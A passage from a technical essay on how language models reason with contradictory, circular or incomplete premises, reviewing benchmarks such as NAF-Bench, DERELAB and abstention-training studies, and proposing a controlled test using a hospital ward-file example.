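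| Correct reports of contradiction, 36 systems with no solution | 64% | 16% |

The models stopped reporting contradictions whether or not there were any. Their most common mistake on the constraint twins was answering UNDERDETERMINED, so one wrong label largely replaced another. The four models showed the same weakness on ordinary constraint problems unrelated to truth. When those problems had no solution, the models recognized this in only 3 of 32 responses. The rewriting removes a cue that prompted the models to report contradictions, but it doesn't make them better at searching for a solution.

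Bae therefore suggests rewriting the statements and giving them to an external solver, for example when company policies or laws refer to one another. This is clearly the right way to do the search, because a solver handles a handful of statements instantly and doesn't wrongly report a hard problem as impossible. But someone still has to translate the policies correctly, and the solver should answer only questions about the circle, in case the constraints include a Curry sentence.

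### How much weight the experiment can bear

The size of the effect and the choice of controls make the result hard to dismiss. Bae archived the main hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the models' answers, and reports the predictions that failed. But the main hypothesis came from a pilot study with the same four models, so the experiment confirms a pattern already seen in those models and is weaker evidence about others. The paper is a preprint by one author, who generated and analysed the main data in about a day, using one prompt format in English. Other researchers can't recheck the stored outputs until Bae releases the archive.

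Individual answers were also unstable. Bae ran the prompts in batches to save time, and the other prompts in a batch slightly affected the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the conclusion of a long reply. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, only 175 gave the same label. The changes largely cancelled out. Among the circular systems, 19 gained the label INCONSISTENT and 19 lost it. On those systems, the gap between circular and grounded versions was 27.3 points with batching and 30.5 without. The average effect therefore holds, but a verdict from a single run of one of these models on one set of policies deserves little trust.

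The biggest gap is that all four models are small or mid-sized, and none is among the leading systems of 2026. Qwen's results hint that models which reason at length report fewer phantom paradoxes, as do o1's scores on the island puzzles. But no published result appears to show how a current frontier model handles a mix of solvable and unsolvable circular statements. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that GPT 5.6 Pro and Fable discuss self-reference better than most people. That may well be true, but a model that discusses Gödel's theorem well may still fail to solve a circle of five statements.

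In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers gave models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it's false, and asked them to reflect on any inner sense of conflict. They wanted to see whether the models talked about themselves, and the task had no correct truth value to find. Bae also cites a 2026 preprint by Maikel Leyva, closer to the four-valued reasoner described earlier, which tests whether a model's separate answers about asserting and denying a statement, including the liar sentence, can be read as gaps or gluts.

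### No test of Curry sentences

There also appears to be no published experiment on whether a Curry sentence leads a language model to accept its consequence, K. This is surprising, since a check for contradictions can miss K.

Bae's four labels wouldn't work for such a test. The only classical assignment that fits K makes the Moon claim true, so the correct label would be TRUE, and a model would be scored as correct for drawing a conclusion it should refuse to draw.

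An experimenter could instead adapt the test suggested for explosion and ask the model whether we can learn from the ward file that Ben has a sister, with and without a Curry sentence that has this consequence. A third version could replace the Curry sentence with "if the pharmacy is open, Ben has a sister". The answer should then be yes, because the pharmacy is open according to premise (4). A model that still answered no would merely be rejecting odd conditionals.

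Curry's paradox probably appears many times in models' training data, so the usual wording might test their memory. The experimenter could hide the structure by splitting it between two notes in the file. Note 1 would read "if note 2 is true, Ben has a sister", and note 2 would read "note 1 is true". Neither note refers to itself, but together they support the same derivation as K.

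## Instructing or training a model to withhold an inference

Most experiments so far measured what models do with contradictory or circular statements when nobody has told them which logic to use. A designer who dislikes the results can put a control outside the model, like the checking call in the tax study or the solver that Sequent-Prover learned to use. Putting the restriction in the model itself, through an instruction or further training, would be simpler.

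Withholding an inference could mean three different things. A model could follow a stated set of rules, decline to answer when premises are missing or conflict, or favor a more reliable source over a less reliable one. If asked about Ana, a model that follows a paraconsistent logic would report that the file supports both answers. A model that abstains would reply that it can't tell, and a model that ranks sources would answer yes if entry (3) came from the least reliable person. A good score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on the others.

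### Following a stated meaning of "not"

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a meaning of "not" that the prompt specifies. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses rules like "P is true if Q is not true". In such rules "not" is weaker than ordinary denial. Roughly, "Q is not true" holds when nothing supports Q. Logicians have made this precise in several ways, which give the same answers unless the rules run in a circle. Take two small circles:

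- Even circle: P if not Q. Q if not P.
- Odd circle: P if not Q. Q if not R. R if not P.

Two of the four readings in the test use stable models. These are, roughly, the assignments of true and false in which a statement is true exactly when a rule supports it. The even circle has two stable models, one with only P true and one with only Q true. The odd circle has none, because if P is true, Q must be false, so R is true, which makes P false. Assuming P is false leads to P being true in the same way.

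| Reading | When P counts as true | Even circle | Odd circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | P is true in at least one stable model | yes | no |
| Sceptical | P is true in every stable model | no | yes |
| Well-founded | P becomes true when we work up from settled values, much as in Kripke's rounds | undefined | undefined |
| Negation as failure | a search proves P, where a failed search for Q counts as "not Q" | the search never ends | the search never ends |

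The sceptical answer for the odd circle follows from the definition, although it looks wrong. The rules have no stable models, so there is none in which P is false. The same argument gives "yes" for every other statement, including the claim about the Moon. This is explosion again, for the same reason that the ward premises entailed everything on the counterexample account. The credulous reading of the same rules is not explosive, because it requires a statement to be true in at least one stable model, and there are none.

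Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, 90 of them with a circle, and used solvers to find the right answers. A chain of rules leads from each circle to the question, so a model has to find the circle, work out its value and carry that value along the chain. Each model answered under all four readings, and once with no reading specified.

| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
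|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama3-8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |

Most of o4-mini's errors came under the well-founded reading, where it identified the circle as undefined but then treated whatever depended on it as false. DeepSeek-R1's 31% partly reflects the answer format, because the model often reached "undefined" in its reasoning but didn't select the matching option.

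Some of the weaker models' correct answers were luck. Under the sceptical reading, Llama3-8B got 25 of the 30 odd-circle questions right, but an automatic search of its replies found none that mentioned the lack of stable models. It probably followed the chain to "yes" without detecting the circle. Under the credulous reading, where the answer to the same questions is "no", it got 2 of the 30 right.

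Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 30 right under both readings, and their replies cited the lack of stable models. With no reading specified, both answered "cannot be determined" all 30 times. So an instruction was enough to move these models from a non-explosive reading to an explosive one. But the question was always about the end of the chain, so we don't know whether they would also have accepted an unrelated statement. The main test also gave them rule sets of only one size.

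The result is also some evidence about the circular statements in the previous section. Two recent frontier models can distinguish circles that have solutions from those that don't, at least when the circles consist of rules rather than statements about truth.

### Why banning a single rule is different

The frontier models may not follow the instruction "do not use disjunctive syllogism" as well as they followed a reading of "not". A reading of "not" determines the right answer to every question in the benchmark, whereas a ban on one rule excludes only one way of deriving an answer. A model could obey the ban and still reach the claim about the Moon by reductio, through R1 to R6.

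The ban could also leave Ben without his medicine, as the Logic of Paradox does with its original "if". Logics that reject disjunctive syllogism give different results for Ben, so anyone scoring the answers would first have to choose one of these logics.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has withheld an inference, because the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might reach a conclusion by elimination and then write down a different justification.

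A more promising prompt would state a whole logic. It could give the three values of the Logic of Paradox, with the conditional that permits modus ponens, and ask whether some assignment makes the premises at least true and the conclusion false. That resembles the search for stable models, which the frontier models did well. Relevant logic has no simple truth table, so a prompt for it would have to list rules of proof, making it less like anything in NAF-Bench. NAF-Bench doesn't directly test either logic, because its rules can't state outright that something is false, so premise (3) could not appear in it.

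### Rewarding a question over a guess

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and reward only the right final answer. Such training never shows a model what to do when a problem has no determinate answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, added incomplete problems, which they made as follows:

1. A language model splits a solvable problem into background, conditions and question, and draws its solution as a graph that shows which steps depend on which conditions.
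2. The program picks a condition that the answer depends on, and has the model remove, replace or narrow it.
3. The model rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter checks that the remaining information no longer determines the answer.

One original problem concerns a contest with ten questions, worth 5 points for each correct answer and minus 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version says only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. During training, a language model sorts each reply into one of five classes, which carry these rewards (the examples apply them to Olivia's contest):

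| Reply | Example | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | (29 + 10*b*) / (*a* + *b*), for a gain of *a* and a loss of *b* | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 5 points and minus 2, seven." | −0.3 | 25 |
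| Invents the premise silently | "Seven." | −1.0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues generated 120,000 altered problems for training and built a separate benchmark of 274 problems, which three human experts checked. They compared their method with ordinary training on right answers and with training that rewards "I don't know" on unanswerable questions. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the training hurt performance on problems with nothing missing.

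| Model | Missing premises: right answers only | Missing premises: "I don't know" | Missing premises: new method | GSM8K: right answers only | GSM8K: "I don't know" | GSM8K: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 81.4 |

The new method scores much higher than ordinary training, but only 2 to 7 points above the 50 that a model would get by abstaining every time. The trained models did ask questions and answer conditionally in some cases, so a score near 50 does not mean they always abstained. Abstention appeared early in training, while these more useful replies increased slowly. The same five classes determined both the reward and the score, so the models may have learned this scoring scheme better than they learned to handle missing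 information in general.

Compared with ordinary training, all three models lost 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 to 1.6 points on MATH-500, a harder set. For Qwen3-8B, the average on the general benchmark LiveBench didn't change, but the score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, fell from 56.0 to 53.7. These losses depend heavily on the mix of training problems. In a shorter training run, increasing the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% raised the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K from 92.5 to 82.1, possibly in part because the model abstained needlessly.

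Tong and colleagues describe their benchmark as covering "missing or conflicting premises", but the alterations they define only remove, replace or narrow information. The ward file instead contains too much information about Ana. The two most highly rewarded replies would still suit her case. A model could ask which of the three entries is wrong, or answer that Ana has been screened if (1) and (2) are right and has not been if (3) is right. Whether the training carries over to such cases is untested. Each problem also has only one question, so nothing in the benchmark corresponds to Ben.

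### Training on examples where nothing follows

The idea of teaching a model when to withhold an inference is older. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) argued that a model shown only valid arguments can learn to draw conclusions that its premises don't support. Suppose a model sees many arguments of this form: "Ben is on the list and has a fever; if Ben is on the list and has a fever, he sees a doctor; so he sees a doctor." Then it receives the same rule with only the premise that Ben is on the list. Nothing follows about the doctor, but in early experiments models often drew the conclusion anyway, because no example had shown them when to withhold it.

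Morishita and colleagues therefore added near misses to their training problems, such as a rule with one more condition than the facts satisfy. A third of the problems had the label "unknown", with "None" in place of the reasoning steps. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on logic benchmarks from 42.8 to 52.2. Without the near misses, the average rose only to 49.9, so the near misses seem to have contributed to the gain, though other parts of the training mattered as well.

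The method needs a rule for deciding when nothing follows from the facts, and Morishita and colleagues used classical logic. This fails when the facts contradict each other, because classical logic would label every hypothesis about the ward file both "proved" and "disproved". It would therefore never produce an example where the right response is to withhold the claim about the Moon. A generator could label contradictory files with another method, such as maximal consistent subsets, without changing the rest of the procedure. Morishita and colleagues suggest linear logic, which restricts contraction, for future work.

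### Giving way to a more reliable source

Abstaining is a poor response if the reader already knows which source to trust. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models revise conclusions in light of exceptions and better sources. Their conversations start with default rules such as "red objects are generally cubic", which hold unless something overrides them. Each turn then adds one fact, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion holds. In the default-rule conversations, it also answers whether the fact strengthened, weakened or did not affect the conclusion. Invented names prevent the model from relying on what it knows about real things.

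Some conversations begin with a statement that Expert A is generally more reliable than Expert B. If the two contradict each other, the model should accept A's claim, regardless of who speaks first. In a subtler pattern, B claims that one link in a chain of rules doesn't hold, and A supplies another rule that restores the conclusion without using that link. Ranking sources by reliability resembles Roos's ranking of premises.

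Most of the other conflicts in the test are milder than Ana's. An exception doesn't contradict a rule that says "generally". If premise (2) said that patients on the ward list have *generally* been screened, Ana would be an exception and the ward file would be consistent.

Models still did this poorly, especially when a new fact defeated a conclusion they had just accepted. On default rules, GPT-5.1 revised its answer correctly in only 3.5% of such cases. Other models could correctly label the new fact as weakening the conclusion and still assert the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled the fact correctly in 95.4% of cases but revised its answer correctly in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

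Reasoning at length sometimes helped. Without it, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, but the gap was only about 1 point when it reasoned. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap was 67 points. The main scores combine source priority with exceptions and irrelevant facts, so they don't show how well models followed the ranking of the two experts.

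### A tendency to abstain is not a missing rule

A prover without disjunctive syllogism can't make that inference on any input. Training a model to abstain changes only how likely each reply is. The model can still make the inference, and may do so when a problem looks different from those in training.

Bao and colleagues tried to repair the weaker models by training small ones on reasoning that a solver had checked, with the rules told as short stories. One model's correct answers on new items in that style rose from 18 to 40 out of 44. On the same items rewritten in abstract terms, its score fell from 30 to 28. A rule of inference should have applied to both versions, so the model probably did not learn one.

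Abstention also applies to the final reply, but an inference can cause harm before then. A model might derive something from Ana's disputed screening, save it as a note, and abstain only when someone asks about Ana directly. A model that has learned to abstain whenever a file looks suspicious would also withhold the answer about Ben, which any logic that passed the ward test would allow.

Such training can still be useful, because a tendency that holds in almost every case may be good enough for many purposes. But someone has to measure how often it fails, and a benchmark of unanswerable questions can't do that.

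### What a convincing test would contain

The core of such a test would be the experiment suggested earlier for explosion, with questions about Ben's medicine, Ana's screening and Ben's sister on the same premises. The prompt should define four answers: yes, no, "disputed" (the file supports both sides) and "not settled" (it supports neither). Two altered versions of the ward file then serve as controls:

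| Question | Ward file | Entry (3) is about Clara, not Ana | Entry (4) is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ben get his medicine? | yes | yes | not settled |
| Has Ana been screened? | disputed | yes | disputed |
| Does Ben have a sister? | not settled | not settled | not settled |

Each lazy strategy fails somewhere in this table. A model that abstains too readily misses Ben's medicine in the first two columns, and one that ignores contradictions answers "yes" about Ana in the first. Explosion would show up as a "yes" about the sister in the first and third columns but not in the second. The version with Clara is a better control than deleting (3), because it preserves the file's length and the word "not". The scores for each cell should stay separate, because an average would hide which mistake a model makes.

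Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) built the pairs in *RPCBench* in a similar way, for recommendation assistants. A language model wrote a request that the available information could satisfy, then changed one premise, sometimes so that the request contradicted itself or the user's records. Eleven models noticed on average only 51.5% of the flaws, but they usually located the ones they noticed and responded sensibly. A test of inference control should likewise score noticing a conflict separately from the answer. It should also ask about the conflict and ask for the answer in separate conversations, because question order affected the results in *DERELAB*. When the question about the new fact's effect came first, Gemma-4-31B recognised only 26.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, down from 97.0%.

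The number of steps needed to reach the conflict should also vary. Premise (2) could become a chain: everyone on the list has an appointment, everyone with an appointment has seen the nurse, and everyone who has seen the nurse has been screened. The version with Clara should use the same chain, so that a failure to follow long chains isn't mistaken for a failure to notice conflicts. The entries should appear in several orders. In NAF-Bench, reordering the rules changed the open-weight models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases, but almost never changed Claude Sonnet 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's.

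Some of the wording should be unlike anything in the training data. Changing only the names is not enough, given what happened when Bao and colleagues moved from stories to abstract rules. Whole styles of problem should also stay out of training, and some files should word the two sides of a conflict differently.

A model that doesn't infer directly from Ana's file that Ben has a sister might still reach that conclusion in small steps, so part of the test should lead it through them. The questioner first shows it (1) and (2) and asks whether "Ana has been screened or Ben has a sister" follows. The model can correctly answer yes. The questioner then reveals (3) and asks whether Ben has a sister. The right answer is "not settled", since the only support for the "or" statement was the claim now in dispute. In the control, (1) is absent and a colleague independently vouches for the "or" statement,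 so elimination is legitimate and the right answer is yes. The last two statements are the same in both conversations, so only a model that keeps track of what supports them can get both answers right.

Testing a ban on a particular rule requires a different control, in which a permitted rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the prompt forbids disjunctive syllogism but allows modus ponens, and the file records that Ben's tablets are in the cupboard or the trolley and that they are not in the cupboard. The model should not conclude that they are in the trolley. If the file also records that the tablets are in the trolley whenever the nurse has finished her round, and that she has finished it, the model should draw that conclusion by modus ponens. Failing to do so would mean that it had learned to avoid the conclusion rather than the forbidden rule.

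The number of trials matters more than usual because the claim is that failures almost never happen. A model that answers correctly in all 30 trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials without a failure, and a hospital might reasonably want a lower rate.
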